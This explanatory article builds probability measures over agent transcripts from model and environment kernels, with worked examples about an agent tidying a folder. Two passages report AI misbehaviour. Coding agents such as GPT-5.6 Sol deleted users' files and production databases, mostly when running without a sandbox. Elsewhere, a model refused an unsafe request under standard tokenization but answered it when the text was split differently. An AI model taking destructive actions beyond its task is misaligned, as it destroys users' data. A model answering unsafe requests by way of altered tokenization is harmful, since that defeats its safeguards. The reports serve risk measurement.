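# Probability measures over transcripts written partly by a language model and partly by its environment

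## What changes when someone other than the model writes part of the transcript?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. Software draws a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For a single reply to a single prompt, the model's probabilities determine how likely any given wording is. In a conversation, users also write part of the text. In an agent run, where a model works through a task by sending commands to other programs, those programs add their results. The full sequence of messages is called the transcript, or trajectory, and the chance that something goes wrong in it depends on the model and on any users and programs that write part of it.

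### Tokens and the probability of one reply

A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies byte-pair encoding, a widely used way of choosing the vocabulary, to the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". Now "dc" is the most frequent pair, and replacing it with e gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, and the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. For English, the procedure starts with about a hundred characters and produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Some vocabularies are larger. OpenAI's documentation for its downloadable gpt-oss models lists token numbers above 200,000.

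Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws the stop token, a special entry that marks the end of the reply. Some systems always take the most probable token, and others use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable ones. The relevant probabilities for the transcript are the ones the software draws from after any such adjustment.

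To get the probability of a whole reply, multiply. Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for a reply made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\, p(\text{stop} \mid x, y).$$

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris.", which consists of two tokens, the word and the full stop. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, the full stop after it 0.8 and the stop token after that 0.95, the reply has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. Without the last factor, the product is 0.72, which is the probability that the reply begins with "Paris.", whether or not it continues.

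The stop token's probability at each step also affects whether the probabilities of all finite replies add up to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that they can total less than 1 even when the next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every step. Suppose the chance of stopping is 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance of never stopping is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2, so half the probability belongs to replies that go on forever. In practice, a cap on reply length solves this, provided we count cut-off replies as possible replies.

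### The probability that a reply has some property

People who test models for safety seldom care about one exact wording. They want to know, say, whether the reply contains a working password. To make that precise, fix a list of the passwords that open something at the time of the test. Every possible reply then either contains an entry from the list or does not. Call the set of replies that do *A*. The probability of the property is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies in that set:

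$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} P(y \mid x).$$

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study the general case in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, where a function gives each string a number and the goal is to find the average under the model. For a yes-or-no property, the number is 1 or 0. They list finding the probability of a harmful output as one use.

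Nobody can compute the sum directly for a modern model, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred tokens, and replies can be longer. The usual method is to sample many replies and count the share that have the property. This gives the right answer on average, but rare properties require many samples. If a password appears in one reply out of 10,000, a tester who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Re and colleagues get more from each sample by using next-token probabilities that the model has already computed. In their experiment on rare events, this cut the variance of an existing estimator by a median of 12 per cent. They equate that modest gain with about 900,000 additional generations, which suggests how much sampling a rare event can require even within one reply.

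Such a number is called a single-turn probability. It may be hard to estimate, but it depends only on the model with its sampling settings, the prompt, and the definition of the property.

### Turns, roles and tools

In a chat, the prompt is the transcript so far. Before the model generates anything, software joins all the earlier messages into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark the boundaries and a header on each message to give its role. OpenAI's harmony format, used for the gpt-oss models, has five roles. "System" messages carry settings such as the current date, and "developer" messages carry instructions from whoever built the application. The other three are "user", "assistant" (the model's own output) and "tool" (output from other programs). The history of a message is everything before it.

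The model's turn starts when the software opens an assistant message and leaves it unfinished, and it ends at the stop token. During the turn, the model may write reasoning that the user never sees and then a visible answer. Harmony labels these as separate messages, but they belong to one turn because no one else writes in between. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, similarly says that the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content and the end of the turn.

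Harmony has two stop tokens. One means that the answer is complete, and the other means that the model has written a tool call, which is a request, in a set format, to run an outside program. The software stops drawing tokens after either one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes the name of a weather function and the name of the city, then ends its turn with the tool-call token. No program has run yet. The harness, which is the software that passes text between the model and everything else, reads the request, runs the function and appends a tool message that reports sunshine and a temperature of 20. It then opens a new assistant message, and generation resumes with the weather report in the history.

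Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in an online course on building agents, asks Meta's Llama 4 Scout model for the weather in London. The instructions prescribe a cycle of a thought, an action (the tool call) and an observation (the tool's result). In the first attempt, nothing stops the model after the action, so it also writes the observation. It reports that London is partly cloudy at 12°C and repeats this in its final answer, although no weather function exists yet. In the second attempt, the code stops generation just before the word "Observation:", runs a dummy function and pastes in the result, so the tokens of that result are not drawn from the model's probabilities. The function returns "sunny with low temperatures" for any city, and the model then answers that the weather in London is sunny.

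In both attempts, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token just after "Observation:". In the first attempt, the software samples from these probabilities, so they are the probabilities of what comes next. In the second, the software ignores them and inserts the dummy function's output. The function always returns the same sentence, so that sentence has probability 1 at this point in the transcript, even if the model would have given it a very low probability. Between the two attempts, the lesson changed a stopping rule in the surrounding code and supplied the function, but it did not change the model.

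Role labels don't always show who wrote the text. The lesson's code pastes the function's output into a message labelled "assistant", next to text that the model generated.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by acting, has a standard way to separate what the agent produces from what its environment produces. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. One rule, the policy, gives the probability of each action given the history. A second rule gives the probability of each observation given the history and the latest action. In one example, the agent exchanges text messages about replacing a light bulb. If it sends "What is the wattage?", the second rule should give fairly high probability to replies that state a common wattage.

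The same division works for language models. For each history, the model kernel gives the probability distribution over the model's next message, which is computed using the product of next-token probabilities above. The environment kernel does the same for messages from users, tools or other agents, and must be specified separately. Together, the two kernels determine the probabilities of whole transcripts, called the joint measure. Neither kernel is enough alone.

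An environment can also have its own memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) model a tool whose answers depend on a stored state that earlier commands may have altered. For example, an agent that reads a file, changes it and reads it again gets two different answers to the same tool call. Even the first answer may depend on something that isn't in the transcript, such as which files were on the disk before the run began.

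### An agent and a folder

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder. The agent may delete the folder straight away, or it may first call a tool that reports, for instance, whether anything in the folder is still in use. The report becomes part of the history, and the model's next turn depends on it. Deletion becomes more likely if the tool reports old temporary files and less likely if it reports unfinished work.

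The risk is familiar to developers of coding agents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, warns that an instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI had also noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user, rather than the model, had made during the run. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

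On OpenAI's test of how well a model avoids destructive actions, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76, against 0.75 for its immediate predecessor and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The gain of 0.01 over its predecessor is too small to be much evidence that the new training helped. The scores also come from test runs in an environment OpenAI made, so subtracting 0.76 from 1 doesn't give the risk to the folder of a programmer with different files and habits.

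Whether a model's mistake does damage can depend on its environment. In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and even entire production databases (Techzine, *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said that the company had looked into a handful of reports of deleted files. According to his statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the deletions occurred most commonly when the agent had full access to the machine, with no automatic review and no sandbox (a barrier that confines an agent's commands to a limited area). The model would try to create a temporary home directory by redefining the setting that points to the user's home directory, and would delete the user's home directory by mistake. The sandbox that OpenAI describes in the 2025 addendum restricts file edits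 to the current workspace by default. A model could therefore write the same faulty command with the same probability on two machines, but delete the user's files only on the one without a sandbox.

In the folder example, a tester could measure exactly how often the model deletes the folder in the first turn. That single-turn probability leaves out every run in which the agent first calls the tool. The outcome of those runs depends on what the tool reports, which the model's probabilities do not determine. The measurement therefore doesn't settle how likely the agent is to delete the folder, or whether that likelihood is a property of the model, the environment, or the two together.

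## How is a probability measure over a whole transcript built?

In the folder example, the agent writes some of the messages and the tool writes others. The probability of the whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of each message given everything before it. The model kernel gives these probabilities for the agent's messages, and the environment kernel gives them for all the others.

### The product formula

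Write *x* for the text already in the transcript when the model first starts to generate, usually a system message and a user's request. Let *y*ₜ be the model's turn number *t*, *o*ₜ the environment's message in reply, and *h*ₜ the history just before *y*ₜ. The model kernel π gives the turn a probability π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ), which is the product of next-token probabilities from the previous section with *h*ₜ as the prompt. The environment kernel ρ gives the reply a probability ρ(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *y*ₜ). A transcript with *T* turns and *T* replies then has probability

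$$P(x, y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_T, o_T) = \nu(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\, \rho(o_t \mid h_t, y_t).$$

The factor ν(*x*) is the probability of the opening text. It is separate from the two kernels because no history comes before the opening text. A tester who starts every run with the same prompt gives that prompt probability 1. In a product with many users, ν depends on what those users ask for. If the transcript ends with a model turn, the formula omits the last ρ.

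These probabilities add up to 1 over all transcripts of the same length. Summing over the possible values of the last reply, with everything before it fixed, removes the last factor, because that factor sums to 1. Summing over the model's last turn removes the next factor in the same way, then the reply before that, and so on back to *x*.

Both kernels have to be defined for every possible history, including those the current model almost never produces. If a developer swaps in another model, some of those histories may become common, and the formula will use the environment's probabilities for them too.

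In the folder example, the user's request is always the same, so ν(*x*) = 1. Suppose the model deletes the folder at once with probability 0.01 and otherwise calls the tool, which reports either "temporary" or "in use". After "temporary" the model deletes the folder with probability 0.6, and after "in use" with probability 0.02. Five transcripts are possible. The table gives their probabilities in an environment where the tool reports "temporary" half the time and in another where it reports this 5 per cent of the time.

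| Transcript | "Temporary" 50% of the time | "Temporary" 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Calls tool, "temporary", deletes | 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2970 | 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0297 |
| Calls tool, "temporary", leaves folder | 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1980 | 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0198 |
| Calls tool, "in use", deletes | 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0099 | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0188 |
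| Calls tool, "in use", leaves folder | 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.4851 | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.9217 |

The three transcripts with a deletion have a total probability of 0.317 in the first environment and 0.059 in the second. The risk of deletion is more than five times as high in the first environment, although the model's own probabilities are the same in both columns. But an "in use" report followed by a deletion is almost twice as likely in the second environment, because the tool gives that report more often.

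Each row stands for many transcripts, since the agent can phrase its tool call in many ways. We assume that the phrasing doesn't affect what follows. If it did, we would have to calculate the probability of each exact transcript and add up the probabilities within each row.

### Where the formula comes from

Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning used this product before language models were connected to tools. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, treat the agent and the environment as two input-output systems. Each system is a complete probability distribution over sequences of actions and observations, so the agent's distribution also covers the observations that the environment will produce. When the two systems run together, the probabilities of actions come from the agent and those of observations from the environment.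 Ortega and Braun call the result the generative distribution. It does not use the agent's own probabilities for observations, which are predictions of the environment and may be wrong, like the probabilities that the model in the London weather example gave to the tool's result.

*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) gives the coupling as a single alternating product of the same form, with no separate opening factor because the agent acts first.

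Marcus Hutter's theory of general-purpose agents uses histories of actions and percepts, where a percept is whatever the environment sends to the agent. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts these histories with a message from the environment, as in a chat, and includes that message's probability as a separate factor in the history's probability. Lu and colleagues, whose light-bulb dialogue appeared in the previous section, say their formulation closely resembles Hutter's and one McCallum published in 1995.

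The kernels in this section depend on the full history because a tool's reply may depend on a command that the agent sent thirty messages earlier. Many studies in reinforcement learning, such as *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which would be too strong an assumption here.

### From finite transcripts to unbounded ones

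Some questions about a run have no time limit, such as whether the agent will ever delete the folder. To answer them, we need a single measure over transcripts of any length, including endless ones. We cannot build it by adding up the probabilities of individual endless transcripts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* illustrates this with an infinite series of fair coin tosses. Each possible series of heads and tails has probability zero, although the probability that some series occurs is 1. There are too many series to include even in an infinite list, so we cannot get that 1 by summing their probabilities.

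The solution is to assign each finite history's probability, as given by the product formula, to the set of all transcripts that start with that history. These probabilities are consistent across lengths, meaning that a history's probability equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations. In the first environment of the folder example, the history "calls tool, 'temporary'" has probability 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and its two continuations have probabilities 0.297 and 0.198, which sum to 0.495.

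Suppose a rule for each step assigns every possible history a probability distribution over the next message. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949, then guarantees that for each opening text, exactly one probability measure over infinite transcripts agrees with the finite products at every length. Weighting these measures by ν gives the joint measure.

The theorem requires that the rule's probabilities add up to 1 at every history and that the rule be measurable. Measurable means, roughly, that the probabilities vary with the history regularly enough for us to average over histories. The second condition always holds for text. Messages are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible histories can go on one numbered list, and any rule on such a list is measurable. Marion (2025) points out in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem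 in Mathlib* that the theorem places no restriction on the spaces from which the steps come. The rule can differ from step to step and depend on the whole past.

Consider an ever-narrower series of conditions on the transcript, each of which concerns only a finite beginning. The proof must show that if no infinite transcript meets them all, their probabilities shrink to zero. Otherwise, some probability would belong to no transcript. Marion supposes that the probabilities instead stay above some positive number ε. Each probability is an average over possible first messages, so there must be at least one first message after which all the conditions still have probability ε or more. Fixing that message and repeating the argument for each later one gives an infinite transcript that meets every condition, which contradicts the assumption that none does. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard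 result, then extends the probabilities from beginnings to all the more complicated events that we can build from them.

Marion carried out the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as part of its shared library Mathlib. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to a sequence of queries and answers, which is similar to a conversation. One kernel gives the distribution of the next query given the earlier queries and answers, another gives the distribution of the answer, and the theorem provides a single probability space for the whole sequence. The answer depends only on the current query, whereas a user's or a tool's reply can depend on everything so far.

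The measure assigns a probability to the event that the agent ever deletes the folder. This is the sum of the probabilities that the first deletion happens at turn 1, turn 2 and so on, and the product formula gives each of these.

### How transcripts end

The theorem applies to infinite sequences, but most transcripts end. We can include finished transcripts by adding an end marker. Once it appears, both kernels give probability 1 to another end marker at every later step, so a finished transcript becomes an infinite sequence that contains only markers after some point. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* treats the stop token of a single reply similarly, building the measure on infinite token sequences and keeping only the text before the first stop token.

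The source of the end marker depends on the system. A transcript may end because a user leaves or because the model gives a final answer without calling another tool. In *SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents with written guidance, a run ends when the environment terminates it or the agent reaches a fixed number of interactions.

A run can also get stuck in a single reply that never ends. If the software draws from the model's full distribution, this has probability zero in theory. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* proves this for every Transformer of fixed depth, the type of network behind most large language models. However long the text becomes, the vectors inside the network stay within a bounded region, so the probability of the stop token never falls below some positive minimum. That minimum may be tiny, and if it were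 one in a million, replies could still average a million tokens.

The guarantee can fail when the software changes the probabilities before drawing. Top-k sampling may exclude the stop token, and so may always taking the most probable token. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the software always took the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its replies, and QwQ-32B, the larger model used as its teacher in training, looped in 4 per cent. More random sampling greatly reduced looping. In one loop, the model repeated a statement about sorted pairs of letters and never stopped. Pipis and colleagues also observed that the longer a model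 repeats itself, the more probability it gives to continuing the repetition.

In practice, a length cap ends such replies, and the harness then has to handle the cut-off text. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a reply as persistent looping only if it both repeats itself and fails to finish before the cap. A cap also makes the set of possible messages finite, as Lu and colleagues note for their dialogue example.

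A transcript can go on forever even if every reply in it is finite. The test that *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* uses for tokens also works for turns. Suppose that, whatever the history, a transcript that has reached turn *t* has at least a probability *f*(*t*) of ending there. If *f*(1) + *f*(2) + *f*(3) + … grows without limit, the transcript ends with probability 1. A constant *f*(*t*) of 1 per cent is enough, and so is *f*(*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1), even though it shrinks towards zero. In the second case, the probability that the transcript continues after *T* turns is at most 1/2 × 2/3 × … × *T*/(*T* + 1) = 1/(*T* + 1), which goes to zero. But if the chance of ending is exactly 1/(*t* + 1) at each turn, the average number of turns is infinite, even though the transcript ends with probability 1.

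Nobody can check such a bound at every history of a real agent, so the simple remedy is a turn limit. Developers sometimes forget to set one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines published agent code and describes an assistant that runs in a loop without a retry cap, time limit or token budget. Whether the loop repeats depends on whether the model returns a tool call or usable text, so the model's output alone determines when the run ends. Weaker models get stuck fairly often. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. In the standard harness, 29 per cent of runs ended in a loop, and an instruction not to repeat the call reduced this to 17 per cent.

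A turn limit also changes what the probabilities measure. Without one, a run can delete the folder, end without deleting it, or go on forever without deleting it, and the probabilities of these three outcomes add up to 1. With a limit, runs that would have continued count as cut off, including some that would have deleted the folder later. If the harness in our example allows the model only one turn, the risk of deletion is 0.01 in both environments, because the model never gets to act on the report. Anyone who quotes a trajectory risk should therefore state the turn limit.

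### Summing out what the transcript does not show

So far, the environment kernel has depended only on the visible history. But a tool's reply can also depend on files that the transcript doesn't show, and a user's reply on wishes that the user never states. Averaging over these hidden facts still gives a kernel that depends only on the visible history.

Call the hidden facts *s*, and let *w*(*s*) be their probability before the run. For each *s*, let ρₛ be the environment kernel that applies when *s* holds, and let νₛ be the distribution of the opening text. The probability of *s* together with a transcript is

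$$w(s)\, \nu_s(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\, \rho_s(o_t \mid h_t, y_t).$$

To find the probability of the next reply given only what is visible, weight each ρₛ by the probability of *s* in the light of the transcript so far:

$$\rho(o_t \mid h_t, y_t) = \sum_s w(s \mid h_t)\, \rho_s(o_t \mid h_t, y_t), \qquad w(s \mid h_t) = \frac{w(s)\, \nu_s(x) \prod_{i<t} \rho_s(o_i \mid h_i, y_i)}{\sum_{r} w(r)\, \nu_{r}(x) \prod_{i<t} \rho_{r}(o_i \mid h_i, y_i)}.$$

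The weights don't include the model's factors because these cancel in Bayes' rule. They appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, but the model's output depends only on the visible history, so π(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) is the same for every *s*. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) similarly split the probability of a history into a part that depends on the environment and a product of the policy's probabilities. Only the environment's part enters their formula for inferring which environment the agent is in. They credit Hutter with treating the resulting mixture of environments as an environment itself.

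An example shows what cancels and what remains. Suppose half of all folders are really disposable. The tool reports "temporary" for 90 per cent of disposable folders and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of folders in use. The first report is then "temporary" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as in the first environment of the table. After that report, the probability that the folder is disposable is

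$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

The 0.99 is the model's probability of calling the tool, and it doesn't affect the answer. The call still matters, because without it there would be no report. If the agent calls the tool again and the errors in the two reports are independent, the second report is "temporary" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a given folder, the tool's reports don't depend on earlier ones, but the visible kernel's probability of "temporary" rises from 0.5 to 0.82, because the first report is evidence about the folder.

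We need to keep the hidden facts in the calculation when they determine whether a failure has occurred. In this example, we cannot tell from the transcript alone whether a deleted folder was still needed. The agent deletes the folder with probability 0.317, as before. For a folder in use, the probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.087. Since half the folders are in use, the agent deletes a folder that someone still needs with probability 0.044, which is about a seventh of all deletions.

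Hidden facts can also change during a run, as when an agent edits a file. Li and colleagues handle this with two kernels inside the environment. One gives the next hidden state after an action, and the other gives the observation the agent receives. To sum out a changing state, we keep a running probability for each possible state. After each action, we redistribute these probabilities according to the first kernel. After each observation, we multiply each one by the probability of that observation in that state, then rescale them to sum to 1. The model's factors cancel here too, because the model still chooses its actions based on the visible history, even though they alter the files.

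One kernel on visible histories can therefore describe the environment, however complicated it is inside. This kernel depends on the starting weights *w*, which describe a particular population of folders or users. A team whose members keep scratch files in the project folder has different weights from a team that doesn't, and therefore a different kernel, even if both use the same tool.

### When the cancellation fails

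The argument breaks down if the model and the environment both depend on something that the transcript leaves out. Suppose the harness gives the model a private note on whether the folder is disposable, and the log omits the note. With a note that says "disposable", the model deletes the folder at once half the time and otherwise calls the tool. With a note that says "in use", it always calls the tool. The tool call is now evidence about the folder. Given a call, the probability that the folder is disposable falls from 1/2 to

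$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and the tool reports "temporary" with probability 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.37, not 0.5. The tool is the same as before. If the developer replaces the model with one that ignores the note, the figure goes back to 0.5.

We can still use the chain rule to write the probability of the visible transcript as a product. But the factors for the tool's messages now depend on the model as well as the environment, so a tester could not estimate them from one model's logs and use them for another model. The factors for the model's turns are now averages over the possible notes, so a tester cannot get them from the next-token probabilities in a single run.

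A returning user is a more ordinary case. The user remembers last week's conversation, and the model has a memory file about it. If the transcript starts with today's greeting, both sides draw on a past that the transcript doesn't contain. We can fix this by putting the shared information into the history, or by treating it as part of *s* and letting both kernels depend on it. Information that only one side has doesn't cause this problem, because we can average it out of that side's kernel.

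In a 2010 paper, Ortega and Braun consider a designer who has several possible environments and one agent made for each. They combine the agents by treating past actions as interventions, because an agent that doesn't know its environment learns nothing about it from its own choices. The most obvious method, a Bayesian mixture, would use the same weights, including the probabilities of past actions, so the combined agent would treat its own actions as evidence about which environment it is in. This distinction matters when a language model predicts its own environment. But in the private note case, an outside observer is right to keep the action probabilities, because the model's choice reflects a fact about the folder.

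### Several agents

With more than two parties, we also need a rule for who writes next. Call this rule the scheduler, and let σ(*i* | *h*) be the probability that it picks participant *i* after history *h*. The history now contains every message that anyone has sent, but each participant sees only part of it. Let *v*ᵢ(*h*) be participant *i*'s private view, and let πᵢ be the kernel that gives the probability of that participant's next message. If *i*ₜ is the writer of message number *t* and *z*ₜ is the message, the product becomes

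$$P(x, i_1, z_1, \ldots, i_T, z_T) = \nu(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sigma(i_t \mid h_t)\, \pi_{i_t}\!\left(z_t \mid v_{i_t}(h_t)\right).$$

Users and tools are also participants and have their own kernels. The earlier formula is the special case in which the model and everything else take turns and both see the full history. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem still applies if we treat the choice of writer and the message as one step. If several participants are copies of one model, they share a kernel but still have different views.

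*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of how ideas spread among language-model agents, gives a simple example. The agents take turns in a fixed rotation, so σ is always 0 or 1, and each agent has ten turns. They communicate only through a tool that sends messages. In the main version, a new message appears in the recipient's prompt at the start of its next turn. In another version, the recipient sees only a notice that a message has arrived and must call a second tool to read it. The two versions have different view functions, even when the sender, the text and the rotation are the same. In systems with less regular schedulers, where the next writer may be whichever agent finishes first, σ depends on the speed of the machines, which is another hidden fact to average over.

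For any one agent, the environment is the scheduler and all the other participants. Messages that the agent cannot see are hidden state, which we can sum out in the same way. The agent's own factors cancel because they depend only on its own view. The problem from the previous section recurs if we study only a shared channel while two of the agents also exchange private messages. Each agent's public messages then depend on the private ones, so the public record does not split into a separate kernel for each agent.

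The product may also omit a participant. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an exchange in which two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A user had stepped in every few messages and made them write more, though the exchange at first looked like an endless loop between the two models. A product with kernels for only the two agents would have attributed the length of the exchange to them, but the user's kernel was part of the explanation.

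## Which sequence do the probabilities refer to once software sits between model and environment?

In the product formula, each message is a single object that one side writes and the other receives. In a running system, the harness converts messages several times, and the model's next-token probabilities apply to only one of the resulting versions.

In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training agents that use tools, the model calls a calculator to work out 2 + 2. The model samples 21 tokens. The harness decodes them into text, and a parser turns the text into a stored message with the function's name and argument. Before the next turn, the chat template turns the stored messages back into one text with role markers, and the tokeniser splits that text into tokens. These tokens are the model's next input, and they may differ from the 21 it sampled.

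### One text, several token sequences

A vocabulary usually contains long tokens and the shorter tokens that make them up, so the same word can have several tokenizations. Suppose a model's reply is the single word "delete", and the stop token always follows. The model gives the one-token version a probability of 0.6. It gives "del" 0.01 and then "ete" 0.5, so this tokenization has probability 0.005. It gives "de" 0.004 and then "lete" 0.25, so this one has probability 0.001. If these are the only tokenizations, the probability of the text is the sum of their probabilities, 0.606.

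Suppose the model samples the tokens "del" and "ete", and the log keeps only the text. Re-encoding the text gives the single token "delete", because the tokeniser always encodes the word that way. The calculated probability is then 0.6, which is 120 times the probability of the sampled sequence and also differs from the probability of the text.

The sum over spellings is infeasible to compute for a long reply. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, cite a proof that computing it is hard in general and a finding that it usually improves the logarithm of the probability by less than half a per cent over the standard spelling alone. That can still be a large change in the probability. If a reply's natural-log probability is −400, half a per cent is 2, which changes the probability by a factor of about 7.

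The problem arises when someone calculates a probability from stored text, or when the harness feeds re-encoded text back to the model. It doesn't affect a tester who samples replies and counts those that contain a password, because the same decoded text gives the same count whichever tokens the model used to write it.

Dong and Qin measured how often re-encoding changes a reply's tokens. They sampled 2,048 replies from each of four models in three settings, which were addition, school-level maths problems with a chat template, and school-level maths problems without one. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, re-encoding changed up to 5.2 per cent of replies to the maths problems. In all other cases, it changed at most 0.39 per cent of replies. It changed at most 0.08 per cent of the tokens in any setting. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in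 which the model samples "having" as "h" and "aving", and the word returns in the next prompt as "hav" and "ing".

Models can usually handle text that has been split into tokens in an unusual way, but not always. Dong and Qin point to work by Geh and colleagues in which a model refused an unsafe request under the standard tokenization but answered it when the same text was split differently. The text of a history therefore doesn't determine the probability of the next turn unless we also know how it was split into tokens.

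### The token-in, token-out rule

Hugging Face's guide deals with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the tokens that earned a reward. The training software therefore has to know which tokens the model sampled. Hugging Face describes the loop that programmers tend to write first:

1. Keep the conversation as a list of messages, and tokenise the whole list at the start of each turn.
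2. Let the model generate until it stops, then parse its reply and append the parsed message.
3. If the reply contains a tool call, run the tool, append the result and go back to step 1.
4. At the end, tokenise the full conversation and compute the training update from those tokens.

The last step loses the boundaries between the model's tokens and the tool's. It can also produce tokens the model never sampled, without raising an error.

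Hugging Face's remedy is never to re-encode tokens that the software has decoded. The program keeps a running list of tokens, to which it adds the opening prompt, tokenised once, and then the model's tokens exactly as sampled. It still parses each reply to check whether to run a tool, but the parsed version never goes back into the prompt. When a tool returns a result, the program tokenises only that result and adds it to the list. The model's next turn continues from this list, so its context contains the same tokens it sampled. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a multi-turn agent training system that follows the same rule.

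The chat template supplies the role markers that surround a tool result. To get them, the program uses the template to format a dummy conversation twice, once up to the tool call and once with a tool result added. It then takes the extra tokens at the end of the longer version. This works only if the longer version begins with exactly the tokens of the shorter one. Hugging Face calls this property prefix preservation, and it is required only when tool messages follow a tool call.

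Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 had the property. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call if the call is the last message, but leaves the block out once a result follows. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

The guide also discusses replies that reach the length limit and agents that rewrite their history. A cut-off reply causes no problem under the rule. The list of tokens ends at the cutoff, and if the model was in the middle of a tool call, no tool runs.

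Some coding agents do break the rule by replacing dozens of earlier turns with a short summary when the conversation nears the model's maximum input length, so the model no longer gets back the tokens it sampled. As a workaround, Hugging Face treats everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and trains only on what follows, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands. The resulting probability covers only the end of the run, given the edited prompt.

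Saving the sampled tokens isn't enough if the harness has already fed the model different ones. In the earlier example, the model sampled "del" and "ete", but its next prompt contained "delete". Some training frameworks put the sampled tokens back into the record of that prompt. He et al. object that the model's next reply was never sampled from the altered prompt. The correct calculation uses "del" and "ete" in the first turn's factor and conditions the second turn's factor on a history containing "delete".

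### When the harness edits the history

He et al. record each call to the model as a pair, the exact prompt and the exact reply, and don't assume that each prompt continues the previous one. When they trained a coding agent, only 36 per cent of runs fitted into one continuous sequence, and the average run needed 2.4 sequences.

The product formula can accommodate this. Let *g*(*h*ₜ) be the token sequence that the harness builds from the history *h*ₜ, and let π now give the probability of a reply to that exact prompt. Then

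$$P(x, y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_T, o_T) = \nu(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid g(h_t))\, \rho(o_t \mid h_t, y_t).$$

Hugging Face calls the training objective undefined after a rewrite, but the joint measure remains well defined because the model gives output probabilities for any prompt it can receive. The model kernel takes histories as input and is now π combined with *g*, so changing the trimming rule changes the kernel even if the model's weights stay the same. If *g* uses something that the log omits, such as a memory file, the private-note problem from the previous section can return.

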